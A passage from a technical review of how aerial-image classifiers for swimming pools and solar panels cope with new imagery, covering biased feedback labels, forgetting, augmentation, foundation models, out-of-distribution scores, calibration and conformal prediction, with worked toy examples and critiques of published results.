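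Hard negatives are probably only a partial remedy. Parhar and colleagues' classifier still mistook some skylights for panels after training on them, though the test doesn't show how many errors this training prevented. A large supply of hard negatives now exists for French solar panels, because annotators working with *OpenPVMapper* checked 18,337 detections and found that 4,371 were false. The project uses these verdicts for quality control. A new model trained on them could not be tested fairly on the same detections.

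Active learning also uses the current network to choose which images people should label, but it looks for those whose labels would teach the network most. The simplest version picks the tiles about which the network is least certain. For a predicted probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the predicted probability p is 0.5, and falls to 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99. The developer labels the tiles with the highest entropy, retrains the network, recalculates the entropies and repeats until the scores stop improving or the money runs out.

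*OpenPVMapper* illustrates why some labels are more informative than others, although its purpose was to set a threshold rather than to retrain a network. One of its sources, FRPV, gives each land parcel a probability of having rooftop panels. Annotators labelled about 1,200 cases from across the range of scores without seeing the scores. A threshold of 0.90 gave 90% precision and 39% recall, while a threshold of 0.45 gave 62.5% precision and 95.5% recall. Only about half the parcels scoring between the two thresholds therefore had panels, compared with nine in ten of those above 0.90, so a label from the middle group removes much more uncertainty.

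This doesn't measure how many labels active learning would save, and neither does the Negev experiment, which varied the number of labels rather than the method of choosing them. Picking uncertain tiles misses any that the network misclassifies with high confidence, such as a blue roof scored 0.98 or a shaded pool scored 0.02. The uncertain tiles may also be near-copies of one another, such as 50 houses on one estate. Adding some high-scoring tiles and some random ones reduces both problems.

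### Why officials' verdicts make a biased training set

Officials who check flags produce a label each time they accept or reject one, and these labels can serve as training data without separate labeling work. DINUM wanted a direct link between the project team and selected users in local offices so that their reports would reach the developers quickly. The labels are good for finding hard negatives, but they include no pools that the detector missed, because officials only receive what it flagged.

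In the invented register example, training the network on the officials' 1,470 verdicts would teach it a lot about its 900 false alarms but nothing about the 500 pools it missed.

Retraining on only the patches the detector flags could even make it miss more pools. Suppose an area has 100 pools in deep shade, and the detector flags only 20 of them, along with 60 dark patches of terrace. Officials correctly label the 20 as pools and the 60 as something else. Only a quarter of the dark patches in these labels are pools, so retraining may lower the score of every shaded pool. The next version might then flag only 10 of the shaded pools, leaving even fewer examples for the next round of retraining.

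Officials judge whether a pool is taxable rather than whether one exists, so they may reject a flag on a real pool that isn't taxable. If the developer records that rejection as "no pool", the network learns from a wrong label. Officials' verdicts also can't correct for pools that the detector never flags. According to Pirès Beaune and Amiel, a pool can be taxable even when it is empty, but a detector that relies on blue will probably miss an empty pool.

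The solution is to look for pools without using the detector. A tax office already has a list of declared pools and could inspect those that the detector failed to find, 470 of the 500 in the example. Some would have been filled in before the flight or built after it, but the rest would be real examples of what the detector misses, although undeclared pools may differ from declared ones.

*OpenPVMapper* did something similar for solar panels. Its annotators collected 13,366 possible installations from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map, and from manual searches. The database already had a detection within 30 metres of 7,916 of them. Among the rest, the project added the confirmed misses and set others aside when the date of the photograph left their status unclear. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* also used independently located panels to measure recall, and found that the full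 DeepPVMapper process detected 61% of panels, compared with 84% recall in the model's own test.

### How a new region can undo an old one

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the network uses for other regions. If the new examples all come from one region, nothing in training stops the network from getting worse at classifying images from the old region, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

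A toy network with invented weights shows how it can happen. The features are 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the probability of a pool is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the raw score. After training on the mainland, the network uses only colour:

s = 6 × blue − 3

Its developer then fine-tunes it on an island where every pool in the training set has a pale terrace and no blue roof does. It arrives at

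s = 3 × blue + 4 × terrace − 5

| Object | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Island pool with a terrace | 95% | 88% |
| Island blue roof | 95% | 12% |
| Mainland pool on a lawn | 95% | 12% |

The island results are now excellent, and the mainland pool has disappeared. Only a test on old mainland tiles would reveal this.

Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues cite work by Kumar, Wortsman and others which found that fine-tuning can distort what a large network has already learned and make it less reliable on unfamiliar images. Their own experiment doesn't measure forgetting, because they passed each model on to the next survey without retesting it on the previous ones.

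The simplest way to keep a network accurate on old imagery is to include old tiles in the new training set. In the toy example, a few mainland pools on lawns would have made the terrace a poor guide. The developer can also freeze part of the network, as the Negev researchers did with the part that extracts visual features, or keep a separate model for each region. Retraining one model then can't damage the others, but someone has to maintain and test them all.

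### When a better model looks like a building boom

Suppose an area had 10,000 pools in 2022 and 10,300 in 2025. The tax office replaced its model between the two surveys. The table shows how many of these pools each model would find in each set of photographs, ignoring false detections.

| | 2022 photographs | 2025 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8,500 (recall 85%) | 7,725 (recall 75%) |
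| New model | 9,500 (recall 95%) | 9,785 (recall 95%) |

The number of pools rose by 3%, but comparing the old model's 2022 result with the new model's 2025 result gives an increase of 15%. Running the old model on both sets of photographs gives a fall of 9%. Running the new model on both sets gives the right answer, but only because its recall happened to stay the same. To measure change on the ground, the office has to know the error rates for each combination of model and photographs.

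In 2024 France's tax authority, the DGFiP, began a second search for swimming pools that its first search had not found. A pool that turns up only in the second search may be new, or the first model may have missed it. The difference matters to the owner because the back tax depends on when the pool was finished.

*OpenPVMapper* keeps the detections from successive vintages, and most *départements* have two to four. The software matches panels that overlap or lie close together and records the first and last dates on which it detected each installation. A panel that appears in an early vintage but not in a later one stays in the database with its original dates, because one missed detection doesn't prove that the owner removed it.

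This rule recovers many missed panels. With a recall of 61% and independent errors, two vintages would together find 85% of the panels present in both, and three would find 94% of those present in all three. The real gain is probably smaller, since a panel under a tree is likely to be missed each time. The rule also keeps panels that owners have removed, and a skylight mistaken for a panel in any one vintage stays until someone marks it as false. The first date is also uncertain, since a panel installed in 2018 but missed until the 2022 photographs will look four years newer than it is.

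The project releases the separate detections from each vintage as well as the merged map, and keeps earlier releases available. Users can therefore check whether a sudden increase coincides with a new release. The project plans to add results from more accurate models, but the published fields for each installation don't include the version of the network that found it. In 2021, DINUM asked the French tax authority for this kind of record. DINUM said every change to the algorithm, however small, had to be identifiable so that the authority could respond to emergencies, and the project documents it had received did not show that this was possible.

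## Training models to cope with imagery they have not seen

Fine-tuning a network for each new set of photographs requires hundreds of new labels. Researchers have tried to avoid this labelling by altering the training images, including unlabelled new images in training, adjusting the network when new images arrive, and starting from a large network already trained on a varied collection. Each method relies on a guess about how the new images will differ from the old ones.

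### Altering the training images

Data augmentation means changing the training images at random while keeping their labels. For an image x with label y, training then minimises the average loss over many random alterations T:

average over T of L(f(T(x)), y)

Here f is the network. If T makes a pool darker, greener or softer and the label stays "pool", the network has to learn features that those changes don't affect. The developer has to guess the right changes in advance. Pools may also share those features with tarpaulins, so the network may confuse the two.

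Kasmi and colleagues tested several kinds of augmentation on the French solar panel images, where switching providers from Google to IGN had made their classifier miss 70% of the panels. Three of the methods are general-purpose. AutoAugment searches for the sequence of alterations that works best on a dataset. RandAugment skips the search and picks alterations at random, so the developer sets only their number and strength. AugMix applies a random chain of alterations and blends the result with the original image.

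The researchers designed the other two methods for this problem. One applies the same blur to every training image. The other blurs the image, uses wavelets to split each colour channel into details of different sizes, sets a random 20% of the values at chosen sizes to zero, and rebuilds the image.

All but the last network in the table trained on Google images, and the test images all came from IGN.

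| Training | F1 | Panels missed | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation beyond crops and rotations | 0.44 | 1,335 | 99 | 30% | 85% |
| AutoAugment | 0.46 | 1,303 | 102 | 31% | 85% |
| AugMix | 0.48 | 1,277 | 102 | 33% | 86% |
| RandAugment | 0.51 | 1,194 | 140 | 37% | 83% |
| Blurring and wavelet perturbation | 0.58 | 1,005 | 306 | 47% | 75% |
| Blurring alone | 0.74 | 46 | 1,224 | 98% | 60% |
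| Trained on IGN images | 0.88 | 83 | 428 | 96% | 81% |

The general-purpose methods barely helped. The best of them, RandAugment, recovered 141 of the 1,335 missed panels. Blurring alone recovered nearly all of the missed panels, but the network then falsely detected panels in half of the images that had none.

The paper's text reports that blurring reduced recall to 0.6, but its table shows that recall rose to 0.98 and precision fell to 0.60. Blurring therefore caused more false alarms, which can lead to mistaken letters to householders.

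Blurring also looks better in this test than it would in a real landscape, because 44% of the test images contain panels. If 2% of 10,000 tiles had panels, the network trained on blurred images would find 195 of the 200 and raise about 4,960 false alarms. The network without augmentation would find 60 and raise about 400, but its F1 score would be higher, at 0.18 against 0.07.

Kasmi and colleagues recommend combining blurring with wavelet perturbation. With this combination, precision fell from 85% to 75% and the network still missed more than half the panels, although they say it improves the result without sacrificing precision or recall. They also report each network at only one threshold. Lowering the threshold for the network trained without augmentation might have produced a similar balance of errors. Only full precision-recall curves would show whether augmentation made the network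 any better at recognising panels.

Kasmi and colleagues also say that their method uses no information about the IGN images. Yet they set the strength of the blur by eye, comparing the two providers' images until the details missing from IGN's had disappeared from Google's. An operator who already has the new photographs could do the same without labelling anything, but their results are a weaker guide to how the method would work on photographs that nobody has seen yet.

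The blur may have been too strong. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every λ pixels by

exp(−2π²σ²/λ²)

The researchers used a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels. The frames of solar modules repeat every 1 to 1.7 metres, or 5 to 8.5 pixels at 20 cm per pixel, so blurring at that resolution would leave the frames with 4 to 34% of their contrast. The network would then have learned to recognise panels as nearly plain dark rectangles, which would explain the many false positives. This explanation would be weaker if the researchers blurred the original 10 cm images before shrinking them, because the frames would have kept 45 to 76% of their contrast.

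### Using unlabelled images in training

Domain adaptation brings unlabelled images from the new survey into training. The simplest version matches colours. Suppose the blue channel has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in the old photographs, and 120 and 30 in the new ones. Each new value v then becomes

v′ = 100 + 20 × (v − 120)/30

so a blue value of 180 becomes 140. This works well if the camera or the colour processing caused the difference. If the new area simply contains more sea, the same formula makes its pools less blue than the pools in the training images.

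More elaborate methods do the matching inside the network. Before assigning a label, a network turns an image x into a list of numbers, its features φ(x). Training can then minimise two things together:

L(labelled old images) + λ D(φ(old), φ(new))

D measures how much the features of the two surveys differ, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. Some methods compare the features' averages and correlations. Others train a second network to identify which survey an image came from using its features, and train the first network to produce features on which the second does no better than chance.

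Matching features can cause many false detections when pools are rarer in the new area. Suppose half the labelled tiles have pools, the network classifies every labelled tile correctly, and only 2% of the new tiles have pools. If training makes the two sets of features match perfectly, the network must also report pools in half the new tiles, because the same features occur there in the same proportions. At least 48% of the new tiles are then wrongly reported as having pools.

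A developer can avoid this by weighting the labelled tiles to match the new prevalence. However, the developer has to know that prevalence, and estimates of it can be far off when the images have also changed, as in Bonn.

Objects that are absent from the old images cause another difficulty. The features of blue roofs on an island have to match something in the mainland images, and the closest match may be pools. The unlabelled images contain nothing that would correct this mistake.

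### Adjusting the network when new images arrive

Test-time adaptation changes a finished network during use. It doesn't need the original training images, which helps an operator who has only the model. The simplest method uses a step that many networks already contain, in which they standardise each internal feature a:

a′ = (a − μ)/σ

Normally μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training images. Test-time adaptation recalculates both from the new images. Suppose a feature has μ = 4 and σ = 2 in training, and pools average 8, so their standardised value is (8 − 4)/2 = 2. If haze halves every value, pools average 4 and their standardised value drops to (4 − 4)/2 = 0, the same as an average training tile. Recalculating gives μ = 2 and σ = 1, which returns the standardised value to (4 − 2)/1 = 2.

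The same correction can do harm when the content of the images has changed. Even in clear photographs, many blue roofs might raise the mean to 6 and the standard deviation to 3. Pools would still measure 8, but their standardised value would fall from 2 to 0.67. If the program calculates the mean and standard deviation for each batch of tiles, a garden's score also depends on which other gardens are in the batch.

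Another method lowers the entropy of the network's predictions, the measure of uncertainty that active learning uses to choose tiles for labelling. With s as the raw score and p as the predicted probability of a pool, the slope of the entropy is

dH/ds = −s p(1 − p)

For a tile taken on its own, lowering the entropy therefore moves a probability above 0.5 towards 1 and one below 0.5 towards 0. A blue roof with a probability of 0.6 moves towards 1, and a shaded pool with a probability of 0.3 moves towards 0. This helps if most uncertain tiles are already on the right side of 0.5. Otherwise it turns uncertain mistakes into confident ones, which are harder for an official to spot.

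Test-time training gives the network a task that needs no labels, such as reconstructing a hidden part of each new image. Training on this task adjusts the features that the classifier also uses. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *MMEarth-Bench*, using five environmental tasks, 12 kinds of input data and separate tests on familiar and unfamiliar data. They found that pretraining tended to make models more robust when labelled data were limited. Environmental tasks differ a good deal from finding a pool in a garden, so the approach would need to be tested separately on that task.

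Each of these methods also creates a new version of the model with every adjustment. To keep every change identifiable, as DINUM required, the French tax authority would have to store the adjusted values with the flags they produced.

### A benchmark of years and continents

Comparing such methods requires a shared test with a realistic shift. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of such tests. One of them, FMoW-WILDS, uses satellite images from the Functional Map of the World dataset. A model must classify each image as one of 62 types of building or land use, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The main score is the model's lowest accuracy across five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania.

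Average accuracy over all test images could hide a failure in one region. If a region supplies 5% of the images and accuracy there falls from 60% to 40%, the average falls by only one percentage point.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) trained models on 76,863 of these images and found that accuracy was generally worst in Africa. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions* points to the scarcity of data from places such as Africa and Oceania. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because Oceania had even fewer training images than Africa. The 2021 paper's main finding was a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. A model that is more accurate in familiar places therefore tends to be more accurate in new ones too, but the gap between the two doesn't necessarily close.

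Large general-purpose models did poorly on the task at first. In *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4V, now long superseded, labelled 19% of a sample of the images correctly, compared with under 2% for random guessing among 62 classes. The model wrongly labelled images from various classes as "multi-unit residential".

Researchers have since used the dataset to test ways of training larger models. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, while limiting how far its outputs could change. The paper reports that this improved accuracy on images from both new places and new years. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) treats each year as a separate source of training data and gives some years more weight than others.

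The original test changes the year and the region together, which is a weakness. *OT on the Map* (2026) therefore keeps only images from 2016 and 2017 and divides them by country rather than continent, because continents vary so much internally. This leaves 152,196 images from 25 countries or regions. The dataset still tests whole-image labels such as "airport", so it can't measure how often a model would mistake a panel for a pool.

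### Earth-observation foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that first train on huge collections of images, often without labels. A developer then adapts them to one task, usually with far fewer labels than a new network would need. Because the collections cover many places and cameras, new images should differ less from those the model trained on. Several dozen such models now exist for satellite and aerial images.

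In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this specialised training makes models more stable. They took 16 networks, some trained on satellite or aerial images and others on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. For each task, they trained only a small final part and kept the rest of the network fixed. They then degraded the test images in three ways, including simulated cloud, at increasing strength.

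All 16 models became less accurate as the degradation increased. On the four classification datasets, the specialised models were no more accurate than the ImageNet models on clean images and no more stable on degraded ones. Mean accuracy fell to 15% under the heaviest cloud. A model's rank on clean images was a poor predictor of its rank once the degradation reached the third grade, so the model that leads an ordinary benchmark may not be the best one for a hazy survey.

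Because these were the same scenes with artificial damage, they are a better test of how models cope with haze and cloud than of how they cope with a new town with different roofs. *REOBench* (2025) has a similar limitation. It found noticeable losses in performance across six tasks and twelve kinds of alteration, but warns that its datasets may not reflect the world's variety of places and sensors.

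Other benchmarks use real changes. *GeoCrossBench* tests models on images from satellites that record different colour bands. Excluding the researchers' own model, the best specialised models did no better than DINOv3, a general-purpose network. Every model lost 5 to 25% of its performance when the new images had extra bands. A tax office that added near infrared to its photographs could therefore make an existing detector worse until someone retrained it.

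*EarthShift* comes closest to addressing the problem of a new region. It pairs datasets that differ in place, date, sensor or source. On 11 tasks, it compares eight specialised models with general-purpose and conventional ones. It concludes that future research needs to improve robustness as well as performance.

Small differences between published scores in this field deserve little trust. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers on such models that found 46 cases where the scores reported for the same model on the same benchmark differed by more than ten points.

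### Multimodal models on solar roofs

The most favourable results for large models come from work on solar panels. Guo and Weng (2025), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Global Photovoltaic Assessment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 labelled tiles from Santa Ana, California. They tested it without further training on 480 tiles from each of several other cities, including six on other continents. Its F1 score fell by only 0.04 in Sydney and 0.03 in Oxford. The scores of conventional networks trained on the same tiles fell further.

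That loss is far smaller than the French panel classifier's when the provider changed from Google to IGN. However, Guo and Weng changed the city but not the provider. All their images came from Google's map service at one zoom level, where pixels are about 12 cm wide in Santa Ana and Sydney and 9 cm in Oxford. The experiment supports the idea that a large model can cope with new roofs, but does not show whether it can cope with a new camera.

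The test was also smaller than its 480 tiles suggest, because the researchers made them by cutting each of 30 images into 16. The F1 score of 0.95 in Santa Ana appears to be an average over tiles with and without panels, weighted by the number of each. The published recall and accuracy are identical, as they always are with that kind of average. For tiles with panels, the F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best conventional network. If the losses in Sydney and Oxford are based on the same average, they mostly reflect how well the model handles tiles without panels.

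Guo and colleagues tried to avoid retraining by showing GPT-4o similar roofs with checked labels. Their program uses CLIP to turn each image into 512 numbers, finds the three labelled images with the closest numbers, and adds them to the prompt. This raised accuracy from 93.6% to 95.4% across 12 cities. But the labelled examples included images from the same cities as the test images, so an operator would still need someone to label local roofs.

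The researchers then removed each city's own examples from the collection, and accuracy was 96.5% in Kuwait City and 97.8% in Sydney. GPT-4o had scored 100% in both cities without any examples, but the researchers count the new results as evidence that the method works in unfamiliar places. Randomly chosen examples did even worse, lowering overall accuracy to about 91%. Labelled roofs from elsewhere can evidently reduce a model's accuracy as well as improve it.

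The study's overall figures don't match its description of the test. If each city had 240 test images, as described, the overall figures would equal the plain average of the 12 city results, which is 94.4% with examples and 91.7% without. The published percentages instead fit a total of about 860 images, with 232 from Tempe, Arizona, and only 21 from Osage Beach, Missouri. If those counts are right, the examples raised the number of correctly classified images by 15.

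The newer GPT-5.2 was not more robust either. It correctly judged whether panels were present in 59% of the images from Shanghai, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. Without examples, both models missed the panels in one blurry image from the city. Across all 12 cities, GPT-5.2 had a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 81.9%, so its errors were mostly missed panels.

### SAM3 on French images

Large models that trace outlines have had less success with small panels. In the Negev experiment by Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues, SAM3 reached an F1 score of 0.37 on the 25 cm images when prompted with only a phrase. The typical panel covered 69 pixels in those images. A 4 by 8 metre pool would cover 512, so SAM3 would probably score higher on pools.

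The model's main difficulty was finding the panels. When the researchers replaced the phrase with correct boxes around the panels, recall rose by 0.22 on average and precision by 0.14. They conclude that the model mainly overlooked panels or parts of them, and less often confused them with similar objects.

They also tested SAM3 on the French images from Google and IGN and on images of Queens, New York. Scores were higher there, probably because the typical installation was at least four times as large and panels filled more of each image. Given only the phrase, SAM3 did worst on the IGN images.

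However, the researchers in the SAM3 study fine-tuned and tested the model separately on each collection. They had the images to train it on one provider and test it on the other, but did not do so. Kasmi and colleagues suggested testing foundation models in this way in 2024. A tax office would want to know how well a model trained on Google's images works on IGN's.

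## Flagging doubtful predictions without new labels

Better training can reduce a network's errors on new photographs, but some will remain, and the operator doesn't know where they are. A program can try to flag its own doubtful predictions so that an official can check them more carefully. Out-of-distribution detection scores how far an input lies from the training data and sets unfamiliar inputs aside. Other methods adjust the network's stated confidence, compare the predictions of several networks, or check a detection against separate data. The basic forms of all these methods work without labels from the new photographs.

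### Four scores for unfamiliar images

Let z_c be the network's raw score for class c, p_c the softmax probability calculated from it, and φ(x) the features of image x. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = max over c of p_c

When the highest class probability for an image is low, no class clearly stands out. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses this probability as a baseline for detecting errors and unfamiliar images, but warns that on its own it is a misleading measure of confidence.

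The energy score uses the raw scores directly:

E(x) = −ln Σ_c exp(z_c)

Low energy means that at least one class has a high raw score, which softmax probabilities don't show. In the earlier example with 19 classes, lowering every raw score by 5 left the probabilities unchanged, but it would raise the energy from −2.5 to 2.5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar image with an unfamiliar one. Their softmax probabilities are almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

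The other two scores measure distances between features. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the training features for class c, and Σ describes how much features vary within classes. A difference from the class average counts for less if the feature varies a lot among training images.

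The Mahalanobis distance works best when the features of each class form a single cloud around their average. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this assumption by scaling each image's feature vector to length 1, then measuring the distance from the new image to the k-th closest training image.

### A panel with a pool score of 0.97

Suppose a pool detector has learned the shortcut "blue rectangle" and uses only two features, blueness and straight edges. Training pools average 8 for blueness and 6 for straight edges, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Tiles without pools average 1 and 2, with the same standard deviations. A solar panel measures 7 and 8, and the nearest training pool to it measures 7 and 7.5. A real pool photographed through haze, which halves both features, measures 4 and 3, and the nearest training pool to it measures 8 and 6.

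| | Average training pool | Solar panel | Pool in haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueness and edges | 8, 6 | 7, 8 | 4, 3 |
| Raw scores for "pool" and "no pool" | 5.5, 2 | 5.5, 2 | 2.75, 3.375 |
| Probability of a pool | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Energy | −5.5 | −5.5 | −3.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | 0 | 2 | 9.25 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, k = 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

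The detector wrongly reports the panel as a pool and misses the pool in haze. The first three scores would help flag the missed pool, which has a low probability, a high energy and a large distance from both classes. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't flag it, because dividing the feature vector by its length undoes the halving. Real haze would rarely reduce every feature by the same factor, so this score might do better in practice.

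All four scores give the panel a value typical of a pool. If the features follow a bell curve, a Mahalanobis threshold strict enough to flag the panel would also flag at least 37% of real pools, because that many lie further from the average pool than the panel does.

### Why look-alikes escape

The panel goes unflagged because the network never learned a feature that separates panels from pools. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem affects every score calculated from an ordinary classifier. Such scores measure whether the features are unusual or the choice between known classes is uncertain, not whether the object belongs to a known class.

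In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the features of the two overlapped heavily.

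To test how well any score could do with a given set of features, they also trained a simple linear classifier on images already marked as familiar or unfamiliar, which no operator would have. It still confused some of them, even with features from a very large network. A more flexible classifier might have separated a few more, but no score can separate images if the features don't capture the difference between them.

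Researchers distinguish near from far out-of-distribution images. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near cases as new kinds of object in otherwise familiar images, while far cases also differ in appearance and are easier to spot. A panel in the photographs the network trained on is a near case. The paper follows the convention of treating a known object in unfamiliar light as familiar, because the classifier should be able to recognise it. A tax office would still want a warning about a pool in haze, because its detector might miss the pool.

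One remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Adding labelled panels to such a class would probably help a pool detector reject other panels but do little to help it reject farm tarpaulins.

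Another remedy is to train the network to make low-confidence predictions on varied, unfamiliar images. This improved detection of new kinds of object in most tests. But it also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on known objects whose appearance had changed, which makes it a poor trade-off for an office that receives new photographs every year.

### Results on overhead images

Tests on overhead images give little reason to rely on these scores alone. In *RS-OOD*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with RemoteCLIP, a network trained on overhead images and text, and treated 15 kinds of scene, such as bridges and farmland, as familiar. Their method compares parts of each image with two kinds of learned description, one of familiar scenes in general and one of each category, and counts a part as familiar only if it matches both. They trained it on four labelled images per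 category, then on its own confident predictions.

The table gives the AUROC for two standard scores, the researchers' starting point and their full method.

| Image collection | Maximum softmax | Energy | Starting point | Full RS-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCMerced | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| AID | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| EuroSAT | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
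| WHU-RS19 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

On average, the standard scores performed about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. The full method improved on them in every collection, but it still ranked about one pair of images in three wrongly. Ji and colleagues describe the two groups in NWPU-RESISC45 as having virtually no overlap after their method, which can't be right if the AUROC is 0.66. They also mention that some categories occur in both the familiar and unfamiliar groups, which would lower any method's AUROC because some images counted as unfamiliar belong to familiar categories.

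Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, changed only the image collection and kept the same kinds of scene. A ResNet-18 network trained on NWPU-RESISC45 classified 98.2% of held-out images correctly, but only 84.4% of images from UCMerced. Six scores computed from single images separated the two datasets with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. When the threshold was set to assign 95% of the images from one dataset correctly, the scores misassigned 83 to 88% of those from the other. The score of a single tile is therefore weak evidence even when the imagery is unfamiliar.

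Changed imagery can also cause the opposite mistake, in which a score marks a known object as unknown. *OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 157,674 images in 189 classes from five sources, including satellites, drones and infrared cameras. The methods' performance fell by about 20 to 30% when conditions such as angle, height or resolution changed, and by about 30 to 40% when the type of sensor changed. The paper reports that the methods often labelled known classes as unfamiliar. A pool detector that uses such a score to filter its predictions might therefore set aside many ordinary pools after a change of camera.

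The maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest of the scores, did better than most methods that needed special training in the tests by Xiang and colleagues. This doesn't make it the best choice everywhere. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on small everyday photographs. Simple probability scores were best at finding ordinary misclassifications. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the network, how it was trained and how different the images were:

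| Network | Slightly unfamiliar images | Very unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, a conventional image network | Energy and the highest raw score | Scores based on the geometry of the features |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer, a newer design | No clear winner | Mostly scores that measure what a simplified copy of the features leaves out |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could predict a good shortlist of scores from how a network's training features are arranged, but the predictions were reliable only between closely related networks. An operator therefore can't just copy the best score from someone else's benchmark. To choose a score for a pool detector, the operator would need some labelled images of panels, tarpaulins and hazy pools to test it on.

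### Calibration and what breaks it

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among 1,000 tiles with a pool probability of 0.90, a calibrated detector has about 900 pools. A common way to measure the error is to sort predictions into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

Calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, and n is the total.

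Temperature scaling corrects a network that is generally overconfident. It divides every raw score by a number T, which the developer chooses using labelled tiles that were not used in training. For the panel, the difference between the two raw scores is 3.5. With T = 2 it becomes 1.75, and the pool probability falls from 0.97 to 0.85. A real pool with the same raw scores also falls to 0.85, so temperature scaling can't distinguish the panel from the pool.

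The correction is only reliable for images like those used to choose T. Suppose 1,000 mainland tiles score 0.90 and 900 of them show pools. An island has 1,000 similar tiles, plus 800 tiles of blue roofs with the same score. Only half of the island's 1,800 tiles show pools, although the stated probability is still 0.90. Raising T until the score became 0.50 would fix this group but make the detector's other scores less accurate.

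A change of imagery can cause the same problem even when no new objects appear. In Almansour and Tonguz's test, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. A network whose average confidence stayed at 98% through that drop would have been overconfident by about 14 points. Measuring that gap on new photographs requires checking some of the predictions.

### Comparing several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The program averages their probabilities and uses their disagreement as a sign of doubt. If H is the entropy introduced earlier, the disagreement is

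D = H(average of p_m) − average of H(p_m)

where p_m is the pool probability from network m. D is zero when all the networks give the same probability.

| | Five pool probabilities | Average | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.97 | Under 0.001 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.95, 0.10, 0.60, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The ensemble would flag the second object as doubtful but not the panel. If all five networks were trained on tiles without panels, they may all have learned to rely on the same cue, a blue rectangle. Networks with different training images or input channels would probably share fewer mistakes.

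More training data of the same kind can make disagreement less useful, because the networks' predictions become more similar, even for objects absent from that data. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a related method that estimates the uncertainty in a network's last layer. The method got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added examples of the known classes.

### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

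Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. A tile might get {pool}, {no pool} or both, and a tile with both would go to a person. The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%, then takes n labelled tiles that the network did not train on. For each tile with correct label y, the program calculates

s = 1 − p_y

which is large when the network gave the correct label a low probability. It sorts these values and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off q. The set for a new tile contains every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

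With 99 tiles and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A tile with a pool probability of 0.55 gets both labels, while the panel with a pool probability of 0.97 gets only {pool}. Conformal prediction therefore also fails to flag this error, which falls within the 10% it allows.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, even if the network is badly calibrated, as long as the labelled tiles and the new tile are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 tiles is equally likely. The new tile's value of s is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. Photographs from a hazier survey break this condition because their values of s tend to be larger.

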